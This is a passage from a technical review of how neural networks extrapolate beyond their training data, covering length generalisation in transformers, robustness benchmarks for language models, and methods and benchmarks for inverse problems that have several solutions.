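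The arrow models are a clear case of underspecification. Ten copies had almost the same error inside the training range, about 0.3° on the training angles. Outside it, four copies were off by less than 2° on average, three by 8° to 15°, and three by more than 40°. Near 0°, the angle farthest from the data, a copy from the worst group drew X-shaped blobs. The researchers supplied each angle as its sine and cosine, which helped the good copies by keeping every angle within 45° of the training data.

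Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images did not clearly improve extrapolation for any of the four properties. The way a property's value was fed into the network mattered much more. When the team replaced a simple learned scaling of the radius with a standard sine-wave encoding, accuracy outside the training range fell from 51.5% to 7.1%.

Replacing the numeric radius with a sentence stating it, encoded by a pretrained text model, had a larger effect. Accuracy stayed at 100% on the training radii but fell to 13.3% on radii between them and to zero on radii outside their range. The model apparently treated each sentence as a separate label, so it no longer had the information that 12.5 lies between 12 and 13. The team ran this test only once, but the result may help explain how commercial image generators behave, since they take instructions as text.

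Sethi and colleagues also gave eight pretrained image generators written requests for red circles and arrows. The best of them, FLUX.2 klein, put the circle in the right part of the picture 89% of the time and drew the right number of circles 58% of the time. None of the eight followed requests for size. When the requested width increased by 10% of the frame, the drawn width increased by less than 1%. Nobody outside the companies knows what was in the models' training data, but it almost certainly included circles of different sizes. The models seem to have failed to connect the words to the picture, so the result is weak evidence about extrapolation.

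The models handled new combinations of familiar values better than new values, provided they had seen enough other combinations. The team varied how many colours each shape appeared in during training, using about 15,000 images in total. The models drew about 40% of the unseen combinations correctly when shapes appeared in two colours on average, and all of them when the average was six or more. Adding more pictures of the same combinations did not consistently improve the results. The exception was combining shapes with counts, which the models continued to do poorly, mostly because neighbouring objects merged.

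An unfamiliar value of one property can also cause errors in the others. The team trained one model on size, position, shape and colour together. When the requested position was outside the training range, the model never put the object there, and it drew the right shape only 32% of the time, although every requested shape was familiar. When the requested size was outside the range, the model still got position, shape and colour right 100% of the time.

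### Longer sequences and position encoding

For text, the most studied question is whether a model trained on short sequences can handle longer ones. In the best-known early test, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained 20,910 models on tasks such as recognising patterns in strings of symbols. Rocha and colleagues recount that the type of network was a good predictor of success on longer strings, and that in some cases no amount of extra data or training time helped, even though the networks were large enough to fit the training data.

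How a transformer performs outside its training range depends heavily on how it receives word order. A transformer splits text into short pieces called tokens. To process one token, it computes a score for each of the others, converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, and takes a weighted average of the information those tokens carry. Scores based on content alone would be the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", so designers add a position encoding.

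The simplest position encoding gives each position its own list of adjustable numbers, which the network adds to the token there. If the longest training text has 16 tokens, the numbers for later positions never affect the training loss, so they keep their random starting values, like the constant $c$ in the family $g_c$. In a longer text, the network adds these random numbers to every token after the sixteenth.

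Rotary encoding, which many language models use, avoids this. The score for a pair of tokens comes from multiplying two lists of numbers, a query $q$ from the token at position $n$ and a key $k$ from the token at position $t$. Rotary encoding first rotates each list by an angle proportional to its position. The two rotations partly cancel:

$$(R_n q)^{T}(R_t k) = q^{T} R_{t-n}\, k$$

The score now depends on the distance between the tokens rather than their positions in the text. A network that has learned to attend to the token three places back in texts of 16 tokens gives the token at that distance the same score in a text of 48.

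*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) compared the two encodings on a task that depends almost entirely on position. A network with a single attention layer had to copy the token just before the last one. It was trained on random sequences of 8 to 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 20. On sequences of 48 tokens, the rotary version was right 83% of the time. The version with separate numbers for each position was right about 7% of the time on sequences longer than those in training, where guessing would give 5%. Stretching or rescaling its position numbers after training did not help. Earlier researchers had found that assigning random position numbers from a wider range during training does help, because it trains the network on high positions even though the texts stay short.

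The rotary network's accuracy still fell somewhat with length, and Singh and colleagues explain why. The softmax weights always add up to 1, so every extra token takes a little weight from the one that matters. In a sequence of $L$ tokens, the weight on the right token is

$$a(L) = \frac{1}{1 + (L-1)\,r}$$

where $r$ is the average weight of the other tokens relative to the right one. If $r$ is 0.02, the right token gets 77% of the weight at 16 tokens, 52% at 48 and only 5% at 1,000.

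The cancelling rotations also leave part of the extrapolation problem unsolved. In a sequence of 48 tokens, some pairs are farther apart than any pair in training. The training data constrained the scores only at the distances it contained, and nothing in the formula keeps scores low at longer distances. In a variant without the softmax, Singh and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 96% inside the training range to 7% at 48 tokens.

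Rotary encoding therefore does not guarantee length generalisation, and *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that it may make it worse. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) made the broadest recent comparison in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They trained small transformers of three sizes with nine position encodings on inputs of up to 32 items, then tested them on up to 256. No encoding was best on every task. The models generalised well when deciding which of two symbols was more common. For matching brackets nested to any depth, only one of the 27 designs succeeded, in one run out of five, and it had no position encoding.

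In this comparison, the networks failed some tasks even at the lengths they were trained on. One task was to say whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Even with eight-bit strings, the networks got only 50% to 59% of their own training examples right. Another task used look-ups, in which the network finds the last earlier occurrence of a symbol and outputs what came next. The networks learned to do a single look-up, and some designs could do it with 256 items. But they learned to chain two look-ups only for the shortest inputs and never learned to chain three, even when the test inputs were as long as the training ones. A test that used only long inputs would have made these look like failures of extrapolation.

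### Altered problems and chained steps

Outsiders cannot say which problems were in a large language model's training data, so they often alter a well-known problem and measure how far accuracy falls. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) did this in a test called GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 school mathematics problems into templates and fills in new names and numbers (described in *GSM-SEM*, 2026). In a harder version, adding a single clause cut accuracy by up to 65%. The researchers concluded that the models "cannot perform genuine logical reasoning" and instead repeat steps from their training data. Dziri and colleagues (2023) had found that accuracy collapsed as problems such as long multiplication required more steps.

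The conclusion about reasoning was too strong. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the comparison for 20 language models, using a statistical method that allows for differences between problems. Changing the names and numbers in the problems had a significant effect on only eight models. The altered problems tended to contain larger numbers, which explained part or all of the decline in several cases. Larger numbers are harder to calculate with, but they may also be rarer in training data, so the decline could still include some extrapolation error. Only two models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns.

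Newer models handle such changes better, but not uniformly. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rewrote problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways, some of which distorted the text or laid it out unusually. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, and Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%. The accuracy of some open-weight models, whose parameters are public, fell to zero on certain formats. The mathematics stayed the same, so the format must have caused these losses. GPT-5.4's developers may have trained it on similar formats, so its smaller loss doesn't show that it extrapolates better.

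*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) gradually altered the same 100 school problems. Changes of wording and format hardly affected the stronger models, but their accuracy collapsed on questions with an impossible premise, where the right response is to point out that there is no answer. A plausible reason is that school problems nearly always have an answer, so training on them provides few examples where a model should decline to give one.

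Language models do much better on chained problems when they can write out intermediate steps. Altabaa and colleagues gave their tasks to five pretrained language models with this reasoning switched off. As inputs grew to 128 items, the models remained reliable only at simple detection, such as checking whether a given link appears in a list. They failed to decide which of two symbols was more common, a task that the small transformers had learned. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at 128 items, with exceptions including binary addition. Written steps may help because they turn one long, unfamiliar problem into many short ones that each resemble something in the training data, so that no single step requires extrapolation.

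### Right once and right every time

Models that solve hard problems still make elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often, using 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

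Much of this gap could come from small error rates compounding over several answers, rather than from the models failing just outside their training data. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time, even if every question comes from the middle of its training range.

Repeated tries at the same question are especially uninformative about extrapolation, because the input, and therefore its distance from the training data, is the same each time. If a language model answers correctly once and wrongly the next time, the difference comes from the randomness in how it generates words. The ten arrow models, in contrast, gave different answers because each copy had learned a different rule. Variants of a question are a little more informative, since one might resemble the training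 data more closely than another, but nobody has measured whether the failures follow that pattern.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had already answered it incorrectly. The test is therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but not for estimating how often models fail in ordinary use. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

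*HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of vision, found much more consistent failures. Models had three tries at each question and needed only one success, yet the best model solved just 27.5% of the counting questions. For 61.8% of these questions, every model failed all three tries. These models clearly lack some ability, but this too could be a weakness inside the training range. Showing that extrapolation is the cause would require varying the number of objects relative to the training data, as Sethi and colleagues did.

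### Proofs of open problems

Mathematics is the hardest case for the view that these models only interpolate. In the autumn of 2026, AI helped solve famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Kelly and colleagues mention a version of the more general hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The training data cannot have contained these proofs, because nobody had found them yet.

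The models may have recombined familiar steps. A long proof can be new as a whole while each of its steps applies a known technique, much as a metal can combine a familiar strength with a familiar degree of hardening. Mathematics also allows many attempts, because a checker can reject the wrong ones. If a model finds a valid proof once in 1,000 tries, then 5,000 tries will produce at least one with a probability of 99.3%. A system with a checker can therefore reach a result far from its training data even if its model is unreliable there. A model that predicts $x^2$ at $x = 4$ makes a single prediction, with no checker to reject a wrong answer.

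The other reading is that finding the right combination itself goes beyond the data. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with 100 plausible moves at each step. That gives $10^{40}$ possible sequences, too many to search blindly. The model must therefore be able to judge, at least roughly, which moves are promising on a problem that nobody had solved.

The choice between the two readings depends partly on what counts as a step. Lean builds every proof from a small set of logical rules, so at that level all mathematics, including human proofs, is recombination. The claim that models only interpolate would then be true but uninformative. The claim is more informative if a step means a technique or lemma that appears somewhere in the training data, but then outsiders cannot check it. The proofs do seem to be enough to reject the stronger claim that models can produce only results close to those in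 their training data.

Freeborn thinks the debate over interpolation and extrapolation is really about whether deep learning systems understand anything. Freeborn argues that understanding comes in degrees, and that a network has some if it has captured a real regularity compactly enough to make reliable predictions from it. Deep learning systems often have this understanding in separate fragments, each reliable in its own area, with no general principles connecting them. Freeborn leaves language models for separate treatment, but the description fits systems that can help with advanced mathematics and still miscount coffee mugs.

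A controlled experiment could help decide between the readings. Researchers could train a model only on mathematics published before a certain year, or remove every text that uses a particular technique, and then set problems that need what is missing. Recombination would be the more likely explanation if the model succeeded only a short way beyond the data, as it did with the circles, whereas reinventing the missing technique would favour real extension. The experiment would be expensive, and researchers would struggle to remove every trace of an idea that also appears in other fields under other names.

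The companies could more easily search their training data for the closest precedent to each important step in the proofs they already have. Knowing how many attempts failed and what hints people gave would also help. Models cannot have memorised the answers to new research problems, such as those in the First Proof tests. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that in June 2026 the best model solved six or seven of the ten problems in the second batch. But such a score does not measure how far the methods needed were from those in the training data.

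## Inverse problems with several solutions

When two values of $x$ satisfy $y = x^2$, a model trained in the usual way to predict $x$ from $y$ typically outputs neither. This can happen in the middle of the training range, even with unlimited clean data, so it is a separate problem from extrapolation.

### Non-uniqueness, noise and instability

Suppose an instrument measures $y = x^2$ and gives a reading of $y = 0.25$. Then $x$ could be $0.5$ or $-0.5$. Even a perfect instrument could not determine which, because squaring discards the sign and both values give exactly the same $y$.

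Noise, by contrast, widens each solution into a range. If the reading may be off by up to 0.05, the true $y$ is between 0.20 and 0.30, so $x$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55 or between $-0.55$ and $-0.45$. A better instrument narrows both ranges but never removes either. *Pointwise Metrics Mislead* (Baattrup, Jeppe and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes randomness in the measurement from information that the measurement loses.

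Instability can occur even when there is only one solution, as in the earlier pair of equations whose solution changed greatly after a tiny change in one figure. Noise, instability and non-uniqueness need different remedies. Repeating a measurement reduces noise, and restricting the solution, as described below, can control instability. Non-uniqueness calls for another kind of measurement, an extra assumption, or a method that can return more than one answer.

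More training data does not resolve non-uniqueness. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026) point out in *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* that the distribution of possible answers can keep several peaks even with infinite data and a perfect model. An ensemble of ordinary networks doesn't reveal the problem, because with enough data all its members converge on the same wrong answer and their agreement looks like confidence.

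### Why squared error gives the average

That wrong answer is the conditional mean, the average of all causes compatible with the measurement, weighted by their probability. To see why, fix a measurement $y$, let $c$ be the model's answer, and let $m = \mathbb{E}[x \mid y]$ be the conditional mean. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(x - c)^2 \mid y] = \mathbb{E}[(x - m)^2 \mid y] + (m - c)^2$$

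(The cross term vanishes because $x - m$ averages to zero.) The first part does not depend on $c$, and the second is smallest when $c = m$. A flexible network trained on enough data with squared error will therefore approach the conditional mean, whatever its architecture.

For $y = 0.25$, with the two solutions equally common in the training data, the expected error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 - c)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.5 - c)^2 = 0.25 + c^2$$

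The answer 0 has the lowest expected error, 0.25, but it does not reproduce the measurement, because $0^2 = 0$. The correct answer 0.5 has an expected error of 0.5, twice as high.

If 70% of the training examples have positive $x$, the conditional mean becomes $0.7 \times 0.5 - 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, which gives $y = 0.04$. If all the examples have positive $x$, the model correctly returns 0.5. The physics is the same in both cases, so the error depends on how the examples were collected.

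Averaging solutions is sometimes harmless. For example, (1, 2) and (3, 0) both solve the earlier equation $u_1 + u_2 = 3$, and so does their average, (2, 1). Any average of solutions is also a solution when the forward model is linear, because the solutions form a flat set. With a nonlinear forward model, the average is usually not a solution.

Changing the loss function helps only partly. Minimizing absolute error gives the conditional median instead of the mean. In the 70% case the median is 0.5, which is correct, but when the two solutions are equally common, every answer between $-0.5$ and 0.5 has the same expected error. With several unknowns, taking the median of each can mix parts of different solutions. For example, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have the median (0, 0, 0), which is none of the three.

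Baattrup and colleagues tested the effect on this function, with $x$ spread evenly between $-5$ and 5 and bell-curve noise of 0.5 added to $x^2$. An ordinary network learned to output 0 for every measurement. The table compares it with a network that predicts a single bell curve and with two methods that can represent both solutions, a mixture density network and a normalizing flow (both explained below).

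| Method | Root-mean-square error | CRPS | Mismatch between histograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 2.88 | 2.49 | 434,000 |
| Single bell curve | 4.05 | 1.51 | 5,400 |
| Mixture density network | 4.06 | 1.29 | 61 |
| Normalizing flow | 4.09 | 1.29 | 53 |
| Normalizing flow, samples averaged | 2.88 | 2.49 | 182,000 |

The network that always answers 0 has the lowest root-mean-square error, but the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) reverses the ranking. CRPS compares the whole predicted distribution with the true value, and for a single answer it equals the absolute error. For $y = 0.25$, the answer 0 scores 0.5, while a prediction that gives each solution a probability of one half scores 0.25. The last column compares the histogram of predicted values with that of the true values, and a perfect method would score about 49. Averaging the flow's samples removed its advantage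 and reproduced the error of ordinary regression.

Some scientists, such as particle physicists, often want the distribution of a quantity $x$ over many events. A histogram of the conditional means of $x$ given $y$ is too narrow for this purpose. The total variance of $x$ is the variance of the conditional means plus the average variance that remains once $y$ is known, and the histogram leaves out the second term. Collecting more events does not widen the histogram.

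Baattrup and colleagues also checked calibration, meaning whether ranges that should contain the truth 90% of the time do so. The single bell curve was the best calibrated, although it was centred near 0, where most measurements have no solution. Good calibration alone therefore does not show that a method has found the solutions.

### Conflicting examples in thin films

*Training deep neural networks for the inverse design of nanophotonic structures* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem in optics. Liu and colleagues trained a network on 500,000 simulated films to predict the thicknesses of a film's 20 layers from the light spectrum it should transmit. Very different films can have almost identical spectra, so the training data contained examples with nearly the same input but contradictory outputs. The network's error had barely fallen after 15,000 passes through the data,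 and a larger network did no better.

Deleting one film from every such pair works only if the remaining examples all follow the same branch of solutions. Liu and colleagues tried this, which left 26.1% of the examples, and the training hardly improved. The remaining examples no longer contradicted each other directly, but they still followed different branches. For $y = x^2$, suppose that only $x = 0.5$ remains for $y = 0.25$ and only $x = -0.51$ for $y = 0.26$. These examples have different inputs, but a network that varies smoothly has to output values near 0 between them. Keeping only the positive $x$ is enough for the square function, but nobody knows how to label the branches for a film with 20 layers.

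### Networks that return a distribution

One way out is to make the network output a distribution of causes instead of a single one. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture density networks*, did this with a weighted sum of bell curves:

$$p(x \mid y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k(y)\, \mathcal{N}\big(x;\, \mu_k(y),\, \sigma_k^2(y)\big)$$

Given $y$, the network outputs the weight $\alpha_k$, centre $\mu_k$ and width $\sigma_k$ of each curve. Training adjusts its parameters to make the observed causes as probable as possible. For $y = 0.25$, a well-trained network with $K = 2$ puts narrow curves at $-0.5$ and $0.5$. If 70% of the examples are positive, the curve at $0.5$ gets a weight of 0.7 and the other gets 0.3, but the centres stay the same. How the data were collected now affects only how probable each solution appears.

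Bishop tried the method on a robot arm with two joints, which can often reach the same point with its elbow bent either way. The joint angles from an ordinary network left the hand a root-mean-square distance of 0.0578 units from its target, compared with 0.0053 for the mixture network. A mixture network can return all the solutions if $K$ is large enough. *Deep learning in nano-photonics* (Wiecha, Arbouet and colleagues, 2021) lists the need to know the maximum number of solutions beforehand as a disadvantage. Training can also be delicate, and Baattrup and colleagues had to set the starting values by hand even for the square function.

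A conditional variational autoencoder uses one or more hidden random numbers, $z$, to choose between solutions. During training, an encoder network turns each pair of $x$ and $y$ into a narrow distribution over $z$, and a decoder network learns to reconstruct $x$ from $z$ and $y$. The loss penalises reconstruction errors and distributions of $z$ that are far from a standard normal distribution. To solve a new problem, the user discards the encoder, draws several values of $z$ and decodes each one with the measured $y$. Different draws can give different solutions, so the method can in principle find all of them. But if $z$ carries too little information to distinguish two solutions, the decoder again has several possible answers for the same input and returns a value between them.

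Invertible networks use layers that can be run backwards exactly. A typical layer splits its input into two halves, $u_1$ and $u_2$, leaves $u_2$ unchanged and computes

$$v_1 = u_1\, e^{s(u_2)} + t(u_2)$$

where $s$ and $t$ are ordinary networks. Since $u_2$ is still available, one can recover $u_1$ by subtracting $t(u_2)$ and dividing by $e^{s(u_2)}$, without inverting $s$ or $t$. The next layer changes the other half. The whole network learns to turn a cause $x$ into the measurement $y$ and some extra numbers $z$, which hold whatever information the measurement loses. For the square function, $z$ has to record the sign. Training also makes $z$ follow a bell curve, so the user can fix $y$, draw $z$ at random and run the network backwards to get a possible cause. A conditional version maps $x$ to $z$ alone and takes $y$ as a side input. This is a normalizing flow, the type of model in the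 table above.

These networks can return as many solutions as the user wants, but they tend to add false ones. The bell curve is connected, while the solutions $-0.5$ and $0.5$ are separate. A continuous map that sends low values of $z$ to one solution and high values to the other must therefore send some values in between to points that are not solutions. Guilhoto and colleagues call these false solutions "bridges" and also found them in flow matching, a more recent method. A mixture network avoids them because it can move weight directly from one curve to the other.

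Flow matching trains a network to carry random noise to the training causes in many small steps. For each training example, the program draws a noise value $x_0$ and a real cause $x_1$, picks a point on the line between them, and trains the network to output the direction $x_1 - x_0$ at that point. The loss is again squared error, so the network learns an average direction. Averaging directions does less harm than averaging solutions, because the average direction changes as the point moves. A point that has drifted to the right is more likely to be heading for 0.5, so the average direction there increasingly points to 0.5.

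Diffusion models, which also start from noise, offer another possibility. Their training can use examples of causes alone, without any measurements. The network then represents the prior, the distribution of causes before anyone has measured anything. Yao, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, explain how the measurement enters later, through the logarithm of Bayes' rule:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)$$

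The first term on the right comes from the trained network and pushes a sample towards plausible causes. For bell-curve noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the second term is

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \nabla_x \lVert f(x) - y \rVert^2$$

which pushes the sample towards causes that reproduce the measurement. Each run returns one sample from an approximate posterior, and repeated runs can find different solutions. A user who changes instruments need not retrain the network, only replace $f$. The price is that every step needs the slope of the forward model or of a surrogate.

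### Tandem networks and gradient search

The other main approach is to stop comparing the answer with the $x$ in the training example and check instead whether it reproduces $y$. Liu and colleagues solved their thin-film problem this way with a tandem network. They first trained a surrogate $\hat f$ to predict the spectrum from the thicknesses, which is easy because each film has only one spectrum. They then froze it, connected an inverse network $g$ in front of it, and trained $g$ to minimise

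$$\big(\hat f(g(y)) - y\big)^2$$

For $y = 0.25$, with an exact surrogate, the answers 0.5 and $-0.5$ now both have zero loss, while 0 has a loss of 0.0625. The error fell rapidly for the same 20-layer films on which direct training had failed.

A tandem network returns only one solution for each measurement, and which one depends partly on chance features of training, such as the starting weights. *AutoTandemML* (Grbcic, Müller and de Jong, 2025) says that tandem networks avoid several weaknesses of variational autoencoders, including difficulty in capturing several solutions. They avoid that difficulty only in the sense that they return a single solution. *Mixture Manifold Networks* (Spell, Ren and colleagues, 2022) trains several inverse networks with one shared surrogate, and each network may learn different solutions. The method then uses the surrogate to select the proposal that best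 reproduces the measurement. This improves accuracy and takes little extra time, but the user still gets one answer unless the rejected proposals are kept.

The neural-adjoint method, which Ren and colleagues developed from earlier work, does not train an inverse network at all. It trains only a surrogate, then runs gradient descent on the input $x$ while the network's weights stay fixed:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \alpha\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x} \big(\hat f(x_i) - y\big)^2$$

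Suppose the surrogate has learned $x^2$ exactly, $y$ is 0.25 and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1. Starting from $x = 1$, the search moves to 0.70, then to 0.63 and 0.59, and approaches 0.5. From $-1$ it approaches $-0.5$. From exactly 0, where the slope is zero, it never moves. Each start finds at most one solution, so the method uses many random starts and can find all the solutions if the starts cover the space well. (An added penalty keeps the search inside the training range, where the surrogate is accurate.)

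Both approaches depend on the surrogate. Wiecha and colleagues warn that a surrogate's predictions can be totally wrong at some points, and an optimiser may end up at one of them. They recommend finishing the search with the real simulator, which often uses up much of the time the surrogate saved.

When the simulator provides gradients, a surrogate is unnecessary. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Solving Inverse Problems with Neural Networks* (Holl and Thuerey, 2024) trains an inverse network directly through the simulator and finds that it can reach better solutions than a conventional optimiser that treats each problem separately, even on the training problems. Misleading bumps in the error differ from problem to problem, so they partly cancel when one network has to fit all the problems. For one-off tasks, though, *A newcomer's guide to deep learning for inverse design in nano-photonics*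 (Khaireh-Walieh, Langevin and colleagues, 2023) recommends conventional optimisation, because generating data and training a network is worth the effort only when there are many targets.

### The 2020 benchmark

In 2020, Ren and colleagues compared six of these methods on four tasks: aiming a projectile (four unknowns, one measurement), inverting a sum of two waves (two unknowns, one measurement), positioning a robot arm (four unknowns, two measurements) and designing a metamaterial. In the metamaterial task, the unknowns were the radii and heights of four tiny cylinders, and the target was a reflection spectrum of 300 numbers.

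Most earlier studies had judged a method by one proposed solution per target. Ren and colleagues argued that users can usually try several and keep the best. They therefore let each method propose $T$ solutions, ran each through the true forward model, and averaged the smallest re-simulation error over many targets:

$$r_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{k \le T} \big(f(\hat x_k) - y\big)^2\right]$$

The table gives the errors for $T = 200$, together with the time needed to produce 1,000 solutions to the metamaterial task.

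| Method | Projectile | Waves | Robot arm | Metamaterial | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-adjoint | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $6.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $6.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | 46.1 s |
| Conditional invertible network | $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | $8.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.25 s |
| Mixture density network | $6.6 \times 10^{-6}$ | $5.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.41 s |
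| Conditional variational autoencoder | $2.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-2}$ | $5.5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.47 s |
| Invertible network | $2.2 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{-2}$ | 0.22 s |
| Tandem network | $7.8 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-2}$ | $5.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-3}$ | 0.50 s |

The neural-adjoint method had the lowest error on every task, but on the metamaterial it took about a hundred times as long as the others. On the three smaller tasks it took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds, while the others took less than a second. The ranking depended on $T$. The tandem network was the most accurate of the fast methods when only a few tries were allowed, but more tries did not improve its accuracy because it always returns the same solution.

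Ren and colleagues also measured how well each method's proposals matched the true posterior on the first three tasks. They left out the metamaterial because computing its true posterior would have taken too much computation. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of samples that is close to zero when both come from the same distribution. **The mixture density network matched the posterior best on all three tasks, with scores of 0.03 to 0.04, but its re-simulation error was between 26 and 390 times that of the neural-adjoint method.**

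The two measures assess different things. Proposals spread with a width of 0.01 around both $-0.5$ and 0.5 are close to the true posterior, but a typical proposal misses the target slightly. A method that always returns exactly 0.5 has no re-simulation error but misses half of the posterior. Pictures of the solutions to the wave task support this explanation, as they show that the conditional invertible network and the variational autoencoder came close to every solution but seldom hit one exactly.

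The comparison somewhat favored the neural-adjoint method, which produced 1,000 candidates for each target, ranked them with its own surrogate, and submitted only the best $T$ to the true model. The other methods submitted random draws. They could also have screened their proposals with a surrogate, and some of the neural-adjoint method's lead probably comes from this screening. In the metamaterial task, the "true" model was a group of networks with a mean squared error of $6 \times 10^{-5}$ against the real simulator, about as large as the winning error.

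### Newer benchmarks

Since then, flow matching has outperformed invertible networks in at least one direct comparison. *How well do generative models solve inverse problems?* (Krüger, Materne and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods for designing gas turbine combustors, with six design parameters and three performance targets. The table gives the average absolute error on the first target, how unevenly the fuel and air mix, for three sizes of training set. In the generative adversarial network, one network learns to propose designs and another learns to tell them from real examples. The Bayesian method combines a surrogate with a random walk that spends more time at more probable designs.

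| Method | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 0.0520 | 0.0118 | 0.0029 |
| Generative adversarial network | 0.0366 | 0.0244 | 0.0174 |
| Invertible network | 0.0500 | 0.0258 | 0.0200 |
| Bayesian random walk | 0.0716 | 0.0713 | 0.0595 |

Flow matching was the most accurate method on all three targets at every training set size, except on this target with 100 examples. The Bayesian method would be exact with a perfect surrogate and a long enough walk, so its poor result probably reflects the surrogate or the tuning. Krüger and colleagues did not test mixture density networks or gradient search through a surrogate, so the study does not show whether flow matching would beat the winners of the 2020 benchmark.

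One simulation of a combustor takes about 96 hours on a single processor core, so Krüger and colleagues used surrogates both to label the training data and to score the designs. For the mixing target, the surrogate's average error against real simulations was 0.0131, more than four times the best error in the table, 0.0029. The benchmark therefore ranks the methods on a simplified combustor and cannot confirm that the best method would be as accurate in the full simulation. *Learning Generalizable Neural Operators for Inverse Problems* (2025) notes a similar limit in its own tests, since even a perfect inverse can have a nonzero re-simulation error if the forward model used to check it is learned.

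With little data, the older mixture density network can still be a better choice than flow matching. Guilhoto and colleagues compared the two on a system whose future depends on a hidden parameter, so one starting point has several possible outcomes. They scored the methods by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a method gives more probability to the actual outcome. With 50 training examples, the mixture network scored 85.6 and flow matching 691.2, but with 10,000 they did about equally well. Guilhoto and colleagues attribute the mixture network's advantage on small datasets to its built-in assumption of a few separate outcomes, and they acknowledge that the method may not suit problems with very many unknowns.

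Some researchers now score diversity as well as accuracy. *Generative Inverse Design with Abstention via Diagonal Flow Matching* (2026) measures diversity as the variance of the designs a model proposes for the same target. For $y = 0.25$, returning both solutions equally often gives a variance of 0.25, but so does returning random numbers between $-0.87$ and 0.87, so diversity means little unless the re-simulation error is also low.

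Yao and colleagues compare each method's whole set of proposed solutions with a reference posterior. Their benchmark has four tasks, including one that infers the permeability of underground rock from a few wells during carbon dioxide storage. In the tasks that use rejection sampling, they build the reference by drawing a large pool of candidates from the prior, simulating a measurement for each, and keeping 100 that fit the actual measurement to within three standard deviations of the noise, weighted by how well they fit. This is slow but independent of the methods being tested. However, a hundred samples are too few to describe a whole map of rock in detail, and the reference is only as good as the prior.

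They found that a method could come close to one true answer and still badly misestimate the range of other possible answers. For diffusion models, the results depend heavily on the guidance weight, which sets how strongly samples are pushed towards the measurement. In theory it should be proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, as in the formula above. In practice, no single weight gave samples with both the right variety and the right average. A strong push made the samples fit the measurements better but often left too little variety among them, while a weak push preserved the variety but shifted the average.

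### Regularisation and priors

Someone who needs a single answer has to choose among the solutions. The traditional way is regularisation, which adds a penalty to the misfit. The best-known form, Tikhonov regularisation, looks for the $x$ that minimises

$$\lVert f(x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly to prefer small solutions. Take the equation $u_1 + 2u_2 = 3$, which has infinitely many solutions. With a very small $\lambda$, the method returns approximately (0.6, 1.2), the solution closest to zero. Another common penalty adds up the absolute values of the unknowns, which favours solutions with many zeros, and it returns approximately (0, 1.5). Both answers fit the data almost perfectly, and only the penalty separates them.

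Regularisation also controls instability. In the earlier pair of equations, changing one figure from 2.001 to 2.002 moved the solution from (1, 1) to (0, 2). With $\lambda = 0.001$, the regularised solution is within 0.001 of (1, 1) for both figures. This is an improvement if the change was noise, but if the true solution was (0, 2), the stable answer is wrong by about 1 in both unknowns.

For $y = x^2$, a penalty on the size of $x$ is the same at 0.5 and $-0.5$, so it favors neither solution. A penalty on the distance from 1 leads to a value near 0.5, and a penalty on the distance from $-1$ leads to one near $-0.5$.

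A prior does the same job in the language of probability. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the prior for $x$ is a bell curve around zero with standard deviation $\tau$. By Bayes' rule, the most probable $x$ is the one that minimises

$$\frac{\lVert f(x) - y \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{2\tau^2}$$

Multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ gives Tikhonov's formula with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. The penalty is stronger when the data are noisier or the prior is narrower. Reporting the whole posterior instead of only its peak shows the other solutions too.

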